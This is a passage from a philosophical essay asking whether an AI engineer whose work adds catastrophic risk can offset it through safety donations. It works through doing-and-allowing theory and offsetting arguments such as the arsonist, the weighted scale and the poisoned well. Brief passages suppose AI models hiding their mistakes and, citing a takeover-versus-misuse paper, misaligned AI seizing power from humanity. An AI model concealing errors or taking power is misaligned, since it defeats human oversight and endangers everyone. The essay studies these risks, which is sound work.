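The engineer is also one of thousands of people who contribute. Suppose 25 people push a heavy cart onto a man when 20 would have been enough. No single person's push was needed, but it would be absurd to conclude that all 25 merely let him die. In a similar example from Howard-Snyder, an assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits across the street, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of the things Sassan could have done would still have left Victor dead, so on Bennett's test Sassan merely allows the death. The repaired version of Kagan's test fails as well,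 because Victor would have died even if Sassan had never existed.

Woollard argues that both tests wrongly assume that people who do harm always affect whether it occurs. The tests work better when applied to the agent's conduct instead of the death. Most of the ways Sassan could have moved would not have involved pulling the trigger, so the shooting counts as something he did. The engineer's contribution is likewise something she did, however many people worked with her. The polluted river case raises the separate question of whether the work is easier to justify when someone else would have done it.

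The crowd does reveal a weakness in C1, which is that doing harm is very common. A chain of events also runs from the cook in the company canteen to the finished model. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that nearly everything people do leads to some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so a constraint against doing harm would seem to require everyone to be as passive as possible. This argument doesn't excuse the engineer, since she foresees the danger and her share of it is 80 expected deaths. But her critics also have to rely on those facts, because the cook counts as doing harm too.

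### Warning the tea drinker

Premise C2 is that the engineer's donation is aid, which helps prevent harm she would otherwise only allow. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh treats offsetting risks as an open problem for anyone who accepts the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A puzzle from Jason Hanna shows why C2 is not obvious.

An agent poisons a teapot in the morning. A man drinks from it every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him. If she keeps quiet, she allows her poisoning to become a killing, but her silence isn't a second act of killing. Suppose she has time either to warn him or to save five strangers from drowning. It seems that she must warn him, whereas if warning him were ordinary aid, she should save the five.

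In another version, five people are about to drink the tea, and the agent can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious man. It seems she must not do this. But if keeping quiet counted as killing, she would have to choose between killing one person and killing five, and she should drive over the one. So the duty to keep one's own past act from doing harm seems stronger than the duty to aid and weaker than the duty not to do harm.

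Ingmar Persson suspects that a special concern with one's own wrongs is self-indulgent. Why should the poisoner care more about her own victim than about anyone else's? Charlotte Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change* (2021), answers that people have special obligations to those they have wronged by putting them at risk. The poisoner must warn the man because she owes it to him, not because she wants to be free of guilt. This obligation is stronger than an ordinary duty to help a stranger, but it doesn't entitle her to kill someone else to meet it. Unruh's answer seems better than appealing to the importance of one's own agency, because it explains why the man could complain if she went to save the swimmers instead.

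Some safety donations are like the poisoner's warning. Suppose the engineer's method makes models more likely to hide their mistakes, and she pays for a tool that finds and removes this flaw. She owes that donation, and it is no more generous than the poisoner's warning. C2 is false for this donation because, if the tool removed all the danger her method had added, nobody would die because of her method, just as the poisoner kills nobody if her warning arrives in time.

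Most safety donations aren't like that. They pay for general research or policy, and her method is a tiny part of the problem. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, which is 10 million times what her work adds. If her donations reduce every part of that risk by the same proportion, they avert 120 expected deaths, but her own work accounts for only about 0.00001 expected deaths of that total. Averting the rest is ordinary aid, which protects people from risks she didn't create and leaves nearly all of the risk she added in place.

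The tea drinker and the swimmers are different people, but the engineer's method threatens the same 8 billion people as every other danger from AI. Suppose she can afford either the tool, which would remove the 80 expected deaths her work adds, or general research, which would avert 120. Everyone she has endangered is safer if she pays for the research. If she owes those people protection, as Unruh's view suggests, it seems that she may choose whatever protects them best. Averting the first 80 expected deaths would then fulfill what she owes, and only averting the other 40 would be a gift.

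So she may owe even a general donation, but it doesn't follow that she may deliberately create the risk that makes her owe it. A man who poisons someone's tea every morning and warns them every noon isn't behaving acceptably, even if his warnings have always come in time.

Unruh also considers what the poisoner should do if she isn't sure whether the white powder was arsenic or sugar. It seems the poisoner may go back for the teapot instead of saving five strangers, even if she is only 75 percent sure it was arsenic. But if the chance were 1 in 100 million, she should plainly save the strangers. The engineer would be excused too if her tiny chance of causing harm threatened only one person, but it threatens 8 billion.

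### If she gives nothing

Suppose the engineer has done the work and decides not to donate. When the neighbour with the harmless job keeps money back, the neighbour merely allows deaths that the money could have prevented. The engineer's position is different if her money would pay for the tool that repairs her own method. Foot's definition of merely allowing harm applies only to a sequence that "did not start by our agency", and the engineer's work at least partly started this one. By refusing to donate, she would let herself do harm. That is harder to justify than the neighbour's refusal, but easier to justify than accelerating capabilities again.

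If her money could pay only for general research, refusing to donate would be closer to what the neighbour does, because the danger from her method would remain whether or not she gave. She may still have more reason to give than the neighbour, if Unruh is right about what she owes to the people she has put at risk.

The duty can begin before the harmful act. In Unruh's example, someone prone to driving home drunk should book a cab before going out, even if the fare is more than the cost of saving a life through an effective charity. For the engineer, finding another job would be like booking the cab. Doing the risky work and donating to general research is more like driving home drunk and giving money to a road safety charity.

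C1 is most secure on Quinn's and Woollard's accounts, and on Bennett's once it is applied to conduct. On those views, none of the complications makes the engineer's work a case of enabling. On Foot's account, C1 holds if she helped to create the danger or started a new stage of it, but not if she only made someone else's attack possible. McMahan's rule doesn't help her, because she didn't provide the obstacle she removed. The original version of Kagan's test clears her, but it also clears the king. She is most likely to count as an enabler on Barry and Øverland's view, but even on that view her work would need more justification than the neighbour's failure to give.

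It is less certain how much C1 can support. The main arguments that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it were made about people who act on their victims fairly directly, and Woollard's caution about machines also applies to the engineer. Still, on most of these accounts, her work does harm in any future where it brings on the catastrophe, and her donations to general research don't change that.

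## An arsonist who pays for fire safety

Even if the engineer's work does harm, it might be permissible as part of a course of action that includes her donations. John and colleagues test this idea on Marvin, the arsonist whose case casts doubt on premise N3. Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside because he greatly enjoys setting fires. Knowing that this is wrong, he then gives a large sum to an organisation that makes new buildings in low-income countries safer from fire, which prevents at least as many deaths.

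Nearly everyone will think that Marvin acts wrongly and that his gift doesn't change this. The gift does nothing for the dead family, and he could have made it without setting fire to the house. Foerster gives a related explanation from Kant's ethics, which requires people to treat each other as ends and never merely as means. Whether Marvin treats the family as Kant requires depends on what he does to them, not on what he does for strangers on another continent.

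Marvin is an extreme case, because he kills for pleasure. John and colleagues compare him with Nikita, who flies from London to Thailand for a holiday and pays for trees that absorb at least as much greenhouse gas as her flight emits. They estimate that her flight causes 0.0009 expected deaths. Many people are comfortable with what Nikita does. Yet she and Marvin both do something harmful and then prevent at least as much similar harm, hoping to make the harmful act permissible. The engineer is more like Nikita, because both impose a tiny risk on each of many people as a side effect. But the engineer's work adds 80 expected deaths, as many as about 89,000 flights like Nikita's.

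Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the paper, left OpenAI in 2021 to join the group that founded Anthropic, another AI company. She now leads the team that shapes the character of its chatbot, Claude, according to Valentine (2026), *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* In that piece, Askell says she does this work because it may make AI go well. She is defending the work itself rather than trying to offset it with something else.

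Askell (2016) had already raised the problem in the blog post *Can we offset immorality?*, which describes someone who eats a steak, doing 10 units of expected harm to future cattle, and gives $50 to an animal charity, doing 50 units of good. By the reasoning of premise N3, doing both is permissible if doing neither is. But the same reasoning would also permit theft or torture if the donation were large enough.

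Someone who cares only about totals can reply that offsetting serious wrongs with donations undermines useful norms and tends to make people worse. Askell finds such replies compelling in the actual world and concludes that people may offset trivial wrongs at most. But these replies depend on facts that could have been different. If nobody ever learned what Marvin did, and he died the day after making his gift, his act would do little damage to norms or to his future conduct, but it would still seem just as wrong.

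### Four kinds of offset

Suppose Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. John and colleagues distinguish four ways he might make up for it. He could catch the brick before it lands, which prevents the harm. If it lands and breaks a bone, he could pay Gemma's hospital bills and help her around the house, which compensates her. He could give to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which spares other people a similar harm. Or he could give to UNICEF, which benefits other people in a different way.

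On standard non-consequentialist theories, which don't judge acts by their results alone, only catching the brick can make dropping it permissible. If Hiroki is certain to catch it, it will hurt nobody, and the reason against dropping it disappears. But like collecting the child from soccer practice, the catch isn't an offset in Foerster's sense, because it leaves no harm to make up for. So on these theories, no offset in Foerster's sense makes a harmful act permissible.

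Compensation fails because Gemma still has a broken foot that she never agreed to. Hiroki owes her the money, and keeping it would be a second wrong, but a rich man doesn't gain the right to break people's feet by always compensating them. Compensation can work when the victim is happy with the exchange. In one of Askell's examples, someone breaks a promise to attend a friend's game and buys the friend dinner instead. If the friend would much rather have the dinner, there may be nothing to complain about. This depends on what the friend wants, so even a dinner that cost ten times as much wouldn't help if the friend wanted company at the game.

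Helping other people does even less for Gemma. The philosopher Victor Tadros has described an exception in which two wrongdoers may have a duty to compensate each other's victims, because each can do that more easily than compensate their own. But someone still compensates Gemma in that case, and the swap only determines who pays for her broken foot, not whether it was permissible to break it.

People who try to offset a harm usually choose a similar good. For example, a parody website that sold offsets for infidelity promised to pay someone else to be faithful. But it isn't obvious why similarity should matter. If a gift that helps other animals can make up for harming a cow, Askell sees no reason why a gift that does as much good for people couldn't also make up for it. John and colleagues suggest that people who cause a kind of harm have a duty to show others that they oppose it, and a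 similar gift does this better than an unrelated one. That may give Marvin a reason to choose fire safety over malaria nets, but it doesn't make arson permissible.

Ordinary judgments of blame are more forgiving. Johnson and Ahn (2021), in *Principles of moral accounting*, gave people stories about everyday harms such as littering. Participants blamed a litterer much less if he or she later picked up the same amount of litter, but still assigned some blame. Picking up twice as much reduced blame further, but the additional drop was only about a quarter as large. Participants were also more lenient when the good act directly undid the harm, such as when the litterer cleaned up the same neighbourhood rather than another city.

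But Foerster argues that a very good act, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, can cancel the blame for a bad act, even though the bad act remains wrong. This requires the donor to care at least partly about the people the good act helps. The engineer may likewise deserve less blame than a colleague who does the same work and gives nothing, even if her work is just as wrong.

Defenders of carbon offsetting have said it resembles catching the brick, because the trees remove the carbon dioxide that the flight emitted. John and colleagues reply that the atmosphere is chaotic, so adding carbon dioxide in one place and removing it in another changes where and when storms strike decades later. Some people will die who would have lived if Nikita had stayed at home, and others will live who would have died. Like Marvin's gift, her trees therefore help people other than those she harms.

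Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, grants that offsetting moves harm from some people to others, but denies that this is unjust. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, replies that the delay before an offset takes effect can increase the risk. Delay could matter for AI too, since a new training method may go into a model within months, while a research grant may take years to make any model safer.

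Nikita could also point out that, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, her flight and her trees together leave everyone's chance of being harmed the same. John and colleagues reject this defence because it would also excuse a mercenary who fires into a crowd and then throws it a bulletproof vest.

### Sorting AI donations

Suppose another engineer's work makes it easier to carry out AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, and some patients die in the attacks. He could make donations of all four kinds:

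| What the donation does | Example | Can it make his work permissible on standard non-consequentialist theories? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents the harm | He funds a fix that blocks every attack his work made possible, before anyone tries one | Yes |
| Compensates the victims | He pays the families of patients who died in those attacks | No |
| Spares others a similar harm | He funds defences for hospitals that his work did not endanger | No |
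| Does others a different good | He buys nets that protect children from malaria | No |

Many real donations would prevent some of the harm the donor causes and some harm from other sources. Suppose hospitals would suffer 990 serious attacks a year without his work and 1,000 with it. He funds a security tool that stops 2 percent of all attacks, whoever made them possible. The tool stops 20 attacks and leaves 980, which is 10 fewer than if he had neither done the work nor donated. But on average it stops only 0.2 of the 10 attacks that his work added, so the other 9.8 still happen. Nearly all of the benefit goes to hospitals that he didn't endanger. He is therefore much closer to Marvin than to someone who catches the brick, even though his work and donation together reduce the number of attacks.

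The original engineer's donations to general research are harder to classify. They don't prevent the harm, since they barely reduce the danger from her own method, and they can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that kills everyone. But unlike Marvin's gift, they protect the people she endangers.

Her donations most closely resemble compensation in advance. On standard non-consequentialist theories, that doesn't make her work permissible, because nobody agreed to the exchange. But everyone she puts at risk gets something from her, whereas Marvin's victims got nothing, so his case alone doesn't show that she acts wrongly. If she spent the money on malaria nets instead, most of the people she endangers would also get nothing, and the comparison with Marvin would be much stronger.

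### A chain of slightly worse acts

Perhaps the standard theories are too strict, and a better theory would let Nikita offset her flight without letting Marvin offset his arson. John and colleagues argue that any such theory has to give up something very plausible. They set out five claims and prove that at least one of them is false:

- Minimal Offsetting: for at least one act that would otherwise be wrong, a donation that spares other people a similar harm can make the act permissible.
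- No Extreme Offsets: some acts are so wrong that no donation could make them permissible.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if a donation can offset one act, then some donation, perhaps a larger one, can offset an act that is only negligibly worse.
- Transitivity: if one act is at least as seriously wrong as a second, and the second is at least as seriously wrong as a third, then the first is at least as seriously wrong as the third.
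- Deontic Density: there are no large gaps in how seriously wrong acts can be, so between a minor wrong and a terrible one there is always something in between.

To see how they clash, suppose a gift can make it permissible to do something pointless that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a stranger. An act with a 2 in 100,000 chance is only slightly worse, so by Non-Arbitrariness some gift can make that permissible too. The same goes for 3 in 100,000, and after 99,999 steps the act is certain to kill. More small steps lead from killing one person to burning a family of six for pleasure, so some gift can make even that permissible.

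Deontic Density ensures enough acts in between to keep every step small. Transitivity ensures that a long series of steps to worse acts ends at a much worse one. So some gift would make Marvin's arson permissible, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets.

John and colleagues respond by giving up Minimal Offsetting, and conclude that Nikita acts wrongly. They suspect that people who disagree are confusing the judgment that someone who has flown ought to pay for trees with the judgment that someone who flies and pays for trees has done nothing wrong.

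A defender of offsetting has to give up one of the other claims. Giving up No Extreme Offsets means accepting that Marvin may burn the family as long as his gift is big enough. If the defender gives up Transitivity instead, a series of more and more serious wrongs needn't end with anything worse than the first act, which is hard to believe.

Anyone who rejects Deontic Density must hold that wrong acts fall into separate groups with a wide gap in seriousness between them. For example, killings by someone who meant to injure the victim badly might all be far worse than killings through recklessness, and donations might offset only acts in the milder group. But an appallingly reckless killing can be worse than a killing by someone who had only a weak intention to injure. There also seem to be risky acts within the gap. If luck determines which group an act ends up in, the act seems worse than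 the milder wrong and less bad than the graver one, and changing the probabilities produces acts throughout the range between them.

Non-Arbitrariness seems the best claim to give up. John and colleagues object that it would be absurd if $10,000 to a workplace safety group could make up for breaking a colleague's arm, but millions couldn't make up for breaking it slightly more brutally. This objection is much weaker if the price rises steeply near the limit. Suppose acts were scored by seriousness, no gift could offset an act scoring 50 or above, and the price of offsetting a lesser act were $100,000 divided by its distance from 50. The price would be $10,000 at 40, $1 million at 49.9 and $100 million at 49.999. The limit would still be sharp, but acts just below it would already be almost impossible to offset.

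A defender of the limit has to explain why it is at 50 and not at 20 or 80. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the hospital engineer's work falls above or below it.

### Breaking a rule and making the world worse

In *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander answered Askell's post by proposing a limit on offsetting: "you can offset axiology, but not morality." Axiology concerns how good or bad the state of the world is, while he treats morality as a set of workable rules that help people live together and trust each other. In axiology, murdering a neighbour is about as bad as failing to make a donation that would save a child, because each leaves one more person dead. Morality forbids the murder but doesn't require the donation.

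For example, someone could build a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year and prevent 1.1 million tons of emissions elsewhere. Alexander can't imagine anyone objecting. Spitting in a stranger's face does far less damage, but he would be uncomfortable offsetting it by donating to a fund that prevents spitting. So he thinks the line should be drawn between acts that break a moral rule and acts that don't, rather than between serious and trivial wrongs, as Askell had drawn it.

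This fits most people's reactions to Nikita and Marvin, but it doesn't show that an offset can make a wrong act permissible. If emitting carbon breaks no moral rule, Nikita's flight wasn't wrong, and her trees only keep the world from getting worse. On this reading, Alexander gives up Minimal Offsetting, as John and colleagues do, and disagrees with them only about whether flying without an offset is wrong. He could instead say that it is mildly wrong to make the world worse without making up for it. But then wrong acts would fall into two groups, and acts that merely risk breaking a rule would again fill the gap between them.

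A bigger problem is that the proposal ties people's protection to what their community happens to expect. Alexander thinks eating meat breaks no rule, partly because there are no bonds of trust between humans and animals. By the same reasoning, a donation could make up for harming members of a minority if their town excluded them from its bonds of trust. He admits the proposal is rough, and he would make an exception for a murder that cured cancer forever.

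In a later post, *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander considers whether any rule forbids people from accelerating capabilities by supporting the AI companies they think least irresponsible. He tentatively suggests that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the rule has broken down so badly that those who keep it lose to those who don't. AI companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so he thinks their supporters aren't breaking a working rule. But he notices that the same argument would also permit someone to take a job as a slightly less brutal concentration camp guard. That is a strong reason to doubt his reasoning, because a wrong act doesn't become permissible just because many people do it.

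A reply to that post, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that a rule against working for a dangerous AI company would apply only to people who believe the company is likely to cause great harm. This would excuse employees who think their company is harmless, but not the engineer if she thinks hers may well cause a catastrophe, even though her own share of the risk is tiny.

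On Alexander's proposal, her donations don't make a wrong act permissible. If a rule forbids her work, averting 1.5 expected deaths for each one she adds falls far short of the kind of benefit that could justify breaking it. If no rule forbids it, her work was permissible before she gave anything, and her donations only keep her from leaving the world worse.

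## Weights on a scale

Marvin's gift does nothing for the family in the house, and Nikita's trees help people other than those her flight harms. An offset seems more likely to work when the same person suffers the harm and receives the benefit. Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, imagines an evil man whose machine will soon give an innocent woman a mildly painful shock. The more weight there is on a scale attached to the machine, the more the shock will hurt, and the scale now holds 7 lb. A bystander can take a weight off only by adding one of his own or by paying a large fee. He could do any of the following:

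| What the bystander does | Result | Deigan's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 lb on the scale | Permissible |
| Adds a 1 lb weight he is tired of holding | 8 lb | Wrong |
| Adds a 1 lb weight and takes a 2 lb weight | 6 lb | Permissible |
| Adds a red 1 lb weight and takes a blue one, because he prefers blue | 7 lb | Permissible |
| Stops the owner's shock, then shocks the woman himself at the same voltage | An identical shock | Wrong |

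The identical shock is a counterexample to premise N3. The bystander could permissibly have done nothing, and the woman is no worse off than if he had, yet he acts wrongly. But the swap of red for blue suggests that something close to N3 is true, because the swap seems fine even though adding the red weight alone would be wrong.

### The swap still does harm

A simple explanation is that the bystander who swaps weights does no harm, because taking the blue weight prevents it. Broome and MacAskill defend carbon offsetting in this way. The blog post *Three kinds of offsetting* (2018) calls this preventative offsetting. When harm depends only on the global amount of something, such as greenhouse gas, people seem able to prevent the harm from their own contributions by paying to reduce other people's. If that is right, the swap is like catching the brick before it lands on Gemma's foot.

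Deigan disagrees. If I unload my gun before pulling the trigger, I prevent my own shot from hurting anyone, but if I unload someone else's gun instead, mine still fires, even though I may have saved a life. Likewise, the blue weight was on the scale before the bystander arrived, and taking it off doesn't stop the red weight from raising the voltage and making the shock hurt more than it would without the red weight.

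He supports this by comparing two cases. In the first, the bystander removes the blue weight, so that the scale drops to 6 lb, and then adds the red one. In the second, the scale has held 6 lb all along, and someone only adds a pound. That person clearly does harm. Everything that happens between the adding of the weight and the shock could be the same in both cases, so if the added pound makes the shock worse in the second case, it also does so in the first.

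So the engineer's donations do not refute premise C1. If her work does harm, it still does harm when she gives money to reduce the same danger.

The usual justifications for doing harm don't apply to the swap either. It is permissible to punch an innocent person if nothing else will save a thousand others, but the swap only gets the bystander a colour he likes. It also doesn't benefit the woman. A doctor may amputate a patient's leg without permission to save the patient's life, but may not amputate the right leg to save an equally valuable left one. Even a large benefit can justify a harm only if the benefit depends on it. A doctor who amputates a leg for some small advantage of his own can't justify it by later saving the patient's life in an unrelated operation. Similarly, the bystander could have paid the fee to lighten the scale without adding a weight.

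The woman hasn't consented, and Deigan thinks the swap would be permissible even if she objected. Perhaps she would consent if she were being reasonable, but then we need to explain why a reasonable person would consent to the swap and not to losing one leg to save the other.

### A different rule

Deigan concludes that philosophers have misdescribed the constraint against doing harm. He suggests that the real rule forbids letting your net contribution to any harm be positive. The bystander who only adds a pound breaks this rule, but the one who swaps doesn't.

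The rule has to apply to the bystander's conduct as a whole. If it required only that each increase have a decrease at least as large, someone could add two 1 lb weights, remove one, and count that removal against both additions. Deigan compares breaking his rule to breaking a promise, where the wrong lies in the whole pattern of behaviour, not in making the promise or in any particular thing the person does instead of keeping it.

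The rule still forbids ordinary harms. Someone who throws a punch contributes all of the harm it does, and could cancel that contribution only by making sure the punch did no harm. Marvin contributes all of the harm done by the fire he sets, and saving people from other fires does not reduce his contribution. The bystander who gives the identical shock contributes all of that shock, even though he spared the woman another shock.

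This lets defenders of offsetting explain why a good act can count even though it didn't require the harmful one, which the necessity exception couldn't do. On Deigan's view, removing the blue weight brings the bystander's net contribution back to zero, so he breaks no rule and doesn't need to justify adding the red one. Deigan can also accept the chain argument of John and colleagues, since it concerns gifts that spare other people a similar harm. His rule doesn't need a limit on how serious an offsettable harm can be, because on a big enough scale, swapping 100 lb for 100 lb seems as innocent as swapping 1 lb for 1 lb.

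Pain can be worse because it is more intense, lasts longer or affects more of the body. Deigan calls these aspects of the harm. Suppose one scale sets the voltage of the shock and another sets its length. He thinks the bystander may not move a weight from the first scale to the second without the woman's consent, even if the longer, weaker shock is no worse overall. So he requires that a person's net contribution not be positive for any aspect of a harm. He doesn't give a full account of what counts as an aspect.

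### Why does it matter which harm it is?

Quinn and Woollard base the constraint against doing harm on people's authority over their own bodies. This seems to explain the swap, because the bystander leaves the woman exactly as she would have been without him. But the identical shock also leaves her exactly as she would have been without it. If we say that the shock on its own imposes on her, we can say the same of the red weight on its own.

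Deigan thinks autonomy is a promising basis for the rule. Perhaps the rule holds because nobody may exchange one harm for a different one without asking. Even if I don't care whether I get no shock or a shock and $200, you may wrong me by choosing the second for me. But Deigan admits that he can't yet explain why the woman's autonomy should depend on whether she gets the owner's shock or the bystander's, since the two could be exactly alike.

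The problem gets worse if the bystander keeps swapping until all seven weights are his. His net contribution is still zero, so Deigan's rule permits this. But the strength of the shock now comes entirely from the bystander's weights, much as it would if he shocked the woman himself. The main difference is that the owner still owns the machine and will shock her whatever the bystander does. If that difference matters so much, the engineer needs to know whether she is tampering with someone else's machine or helping to build one.

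### The same 8 billion people

Deigan builds a case of offsetting from three elements: a harm that will occur whatever the agent does, a quantity that determines how bad it will be, and acts by which the agent can both raise and lower that quantity beforehand. He thinks climate change may fit, with the concentration of carbon dioxide as the quantity.

John and colleagues' objection to Nikita's trees doesn't apply to the engineer because an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, unlike climate change, has no separate group of victims. Her donations protect each of the 8 billion people her work endangers.

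This advantage depends on the catastrophe killing everyone. Suppose instead that it would kill 1 billion people, and that her work made an engineered pandemic more likely while her donations made attacks on power grids less likely. The people most exposed to a pandemic may not be those who depend most on the grid, so she would put some people in more danger and others in less.

It isn't enough for the victims and beneficiaries to be the same people. The woman who gets the identical shock is also the person the bystander protected from the owner. On Deigan's view, the engineer's donations must reduce the same harm that her work increases.

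### Can a probability be the weight?

In Deigan's cases, the shock is coming anyway, and the weight on the scale determines how much it hurts. In the engineer's case, the catastrophe kills everyone if it happens, and her work and donations change only how likely it is. So the quantity that her work raises and her donations lower would have to be the probability of catastrophe.

One way to make this fit is to treat the risk itself as the harm. Everyone already faces some risk from AI, and the engineer makes it larger and then smaller. But philosophers disagree about whether a risk can be a harm. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that a risk can't interfere with people's interests in the way a harm must, although imposing one may still be wrong. Stefánsson replies to Rowe in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, using the example of Beth, who has a dangerous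 heart condition that she never learns about and that never affects her. Stefánsson argues that such a risk can be a harm if we understand objective probabilities in the right way. Bowen (2021), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that risk is harmful in few cases, if any.

Stefánsson's view may not help the engineer even if it is correct, because it concerns objective probabilities, while estimates of AI risk depend on what people know.

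Another way is to extend Deigan's rule from harm to expected harm. Suppose each pound on the scale adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a fatal shock, so 7 lb gives a 7 percent chance. Swapping one pound for another leaves the chance at 7 percent and seems as innocent as before.

But how the machine works may matter. Suppose each weight has its own ball in a drum of a hundred, and the woman dies if the machine draws a ball whose weight is on the scale. The swap makes the red weight's ball fatal instead of the blue weight's. If the machine then draws the red ball, the woman dies because of the weight the bystander added. Removing the blue weight did not help her, so the bystander's net contribution to her death is clearly positive.

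The engineer's risk is more like a ball in a drum than a pound on a scale. Her 1 in 100 million is the chance of a catastrophe that would not have happened without her method. If it happens, the recipe's first ingredient, a harm that was coming whatever she did, is missing. Her donations to general research would mostly have prevented catastrophes with other causes.

She could say that only the total chance matters, since nobody knows beforehand which ball the machine will draw. But that rule would also let me play Russian roulette on you, with one bullet in six chambers, if I had first stopped an assassin who had a one in six chance of killing you. Your total chance of being killed would be the same as if I had stayed at home, but I would obviously have wronged you. The engineer needs a rule that lets her offset the danger she creates by reducing danger from other people, but that doesn't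 permit the roulette.

### Her employer's machine

The engineer works for a company that may be creating the danger, so she isn't a bystander. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more influence than almost anyone on whether Haggstrom will live to 65 or die in an AI catastrophe first.

A company can't treat the danger from its own models as a harm that will happen whatever it does. If it funds research that makes a rival's model safe and then releases a model as dangerous as the rival's was, it resembles the bystander who gives the identical shock.

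An individual employee has a better case. The company would probably build its next model without her, so much of the danger from that model is independent of what she does. She is adding to an existing danger if her work only makes an already dangerous model somewhat worse, but she is helping to create a new one if the model would otherwise have been safe.

### Takeover, misuse and earlier arrival

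Donations can also reduce one danger from AI while increasing another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) compares two ways AI more capable than people could cause a catastrophe. If the AI has goals that its designers didn't intend, it may take power from humanity, since power helps with almost any goal. If it does what people want, someone may use it to build biological weapons or set up a dictatorship.

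Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques make misuse more likely. Training a model on feedback from people makes it more helpful, including to someone who wants dangerous information. Developers can also use the same techniques to give a model harmful goals. They call their conclusion speculative, but it is plausible, because an AI system that nobody can direct is hard to misuse. They see less risk of misuse from research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it.

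Suppose the engineer's effects divide up as follows, in chances per 100 million:

| | AI takeover | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her work | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Her donations | −1.7 | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| Both | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The total risk is the same as before, but she has made a catastrophe from misuse more likely. If takeover and misuse are different aspects of one harm, Deigan's refinement forbids the trade.

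She might reply that a takeover and a deliberate attack are different causes of the same harm, since everyone dies either way, and that causes aren't aspects. But they would be different events, and Deigan doesn't let a decrease in one harm make up for an increase in another. If she described the harm more broadly, as everyone's death from AI, the bystander could likewise describe both shocks as a shock to the woman that afternoon, and Deigan's rule would no longer forbid the identical shock.

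The timing of a catastrophe also matters. Baras notes that carbon offsets usually take effect after the emissions, and this delay might bring a climate catastrophe forward even if the offsets eventually match the emissions. The engineer's stipulated figures include catastrophes that would not have happened without her, but not those that would have happened anyway and came sooner because of her.

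Bringing a catastrophe forward even slightly could outweigh the net benefit of her donations. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, the figure Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a world without superintelligence. A 1 in 100 million chance of losing those years shortens each person's life by about 13 seconds on average. Her donations add back about 19 seconds, for a net gain of about 6. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe will happen with or without her, and that her work would bring it forward by one minute. Each person would then lose another 6 seconds on average, which is almost the whole gain.

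Earlier arrival could also benefit some people. If superintelligence went well, it might cure many of the diseases that now kill people, and about 170,000 people die every day. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching it immediately would lengthen the average remaining life of people alive today unless it had more than about a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. In more detailed versions, the best choice is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it. Haggstrom calls this kind of argument for speed abhorrent. If Bostrom is right, some work that accelerates capabilities may need no offset.

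But Bostrom also points out that the best date differs from person to person. Other things being equal, people who are old or ill have more to gain from an early launch, and people who are young and healthy lose less by waiting for it to become safer. So the same acceleration might help a woman of 85 and harm a boy of 15. The engineer's acceleration then no longer has the advantage of having the same victims and beneficiaries, because the new date suits some people and not others.

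### The poisoned well

Deigan's closest case to that of a salaried engineer involves a well. Someone has already put 100 mg of poison in it, and more poison means a worse headache for the person who drinks from it. An agent adds another 10 mg, along with an enzyme that neutralises at least 10 mg. Adding only the enzyme would be better, but the enzyme costs $950, and someone is paying the agent $1,000 to add the poison. The agent makes $50 and the drinker is no worse off.

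If the enzyme neutralised 15 mg, it would remove 1.5 mg for every 1 mg the agent added, the same ratio as in the engineer's case. The well would then contain 95 mg, and the drinker would have a slightly milder headache than if the agent had stayed away. The drinker seems to have nothing to complain about. An engineer who pays for her donations out of her salary might say the same about the people she endangers.

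In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, Hill imagines three buttons. The first gives you as much pleasure as a martini. The second gives you the same pleasure but adds one expected cancer death in a nearby community, and the third prevents one such death there. Hill thinks it would be wrong to press the second and third together, because you could have had the same pleasure from the first without the risk, and you should have pressed the third anyway.

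The agent at the well can answer that nobody has to spend $950 to make a stranger's headache milder. The engineer's answer is weaker because her donations prevent expected deaths, so she may have had a duty to give some of the money anyway, and because she could earn a salary without adding to the risk.

Who pays the agent could also matter. If the poisoner does, the agent profits from the poisoning, and an engineer whose employer is acting wrongly likewise profits from wrongdoing. Deigan accepts that there may be a separate duty not to benefit from wrongdoing, which an offset would not satisfy.

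The most important difference is that the enzyme works on the mixture of the agent's poison and the poison already there, before anyone drinks it. If the agent had added a poison that causes blindness, no amount of an enzyme that works only on the headache poison would offset it. The engineer's donations to general research seem closer to this second case, because they barely reduce the danger that her own method creates.

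She would do better to donate to something that affects the same quantity as her work, and the best candidate may be the pace of AI development. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that less intense competition between developers would probably lower the risks of both takeover and misuse. Less competition could also restore some of the time that her work takes away. But such a donation works by getting other people to add less danger, and Deigan doubts that preventing other people's emissions is enough to offset one's own. So his rule lets her offset her work in principle, but her actual donations to general research don't offset it.

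## A polluted river

A donation that slows AI development works by getting other people to add less danger. A theory about risk, rather than harm, gives a reason to doubt that such a donation can offset anything. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether someone who raises a risk can make that permissible by also lowering it. They think this is only sometimes possible, and they work out when by comparing people who go boating.

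The boaters live upstream, and their motor boats discharge a toxin that can cause cancer in people downstream. Each motor boat trip releases 100 units, which adds one expected death. Meg runs an extractor during her trip and removes 100 units. Peg goes rowing and releases nothing.

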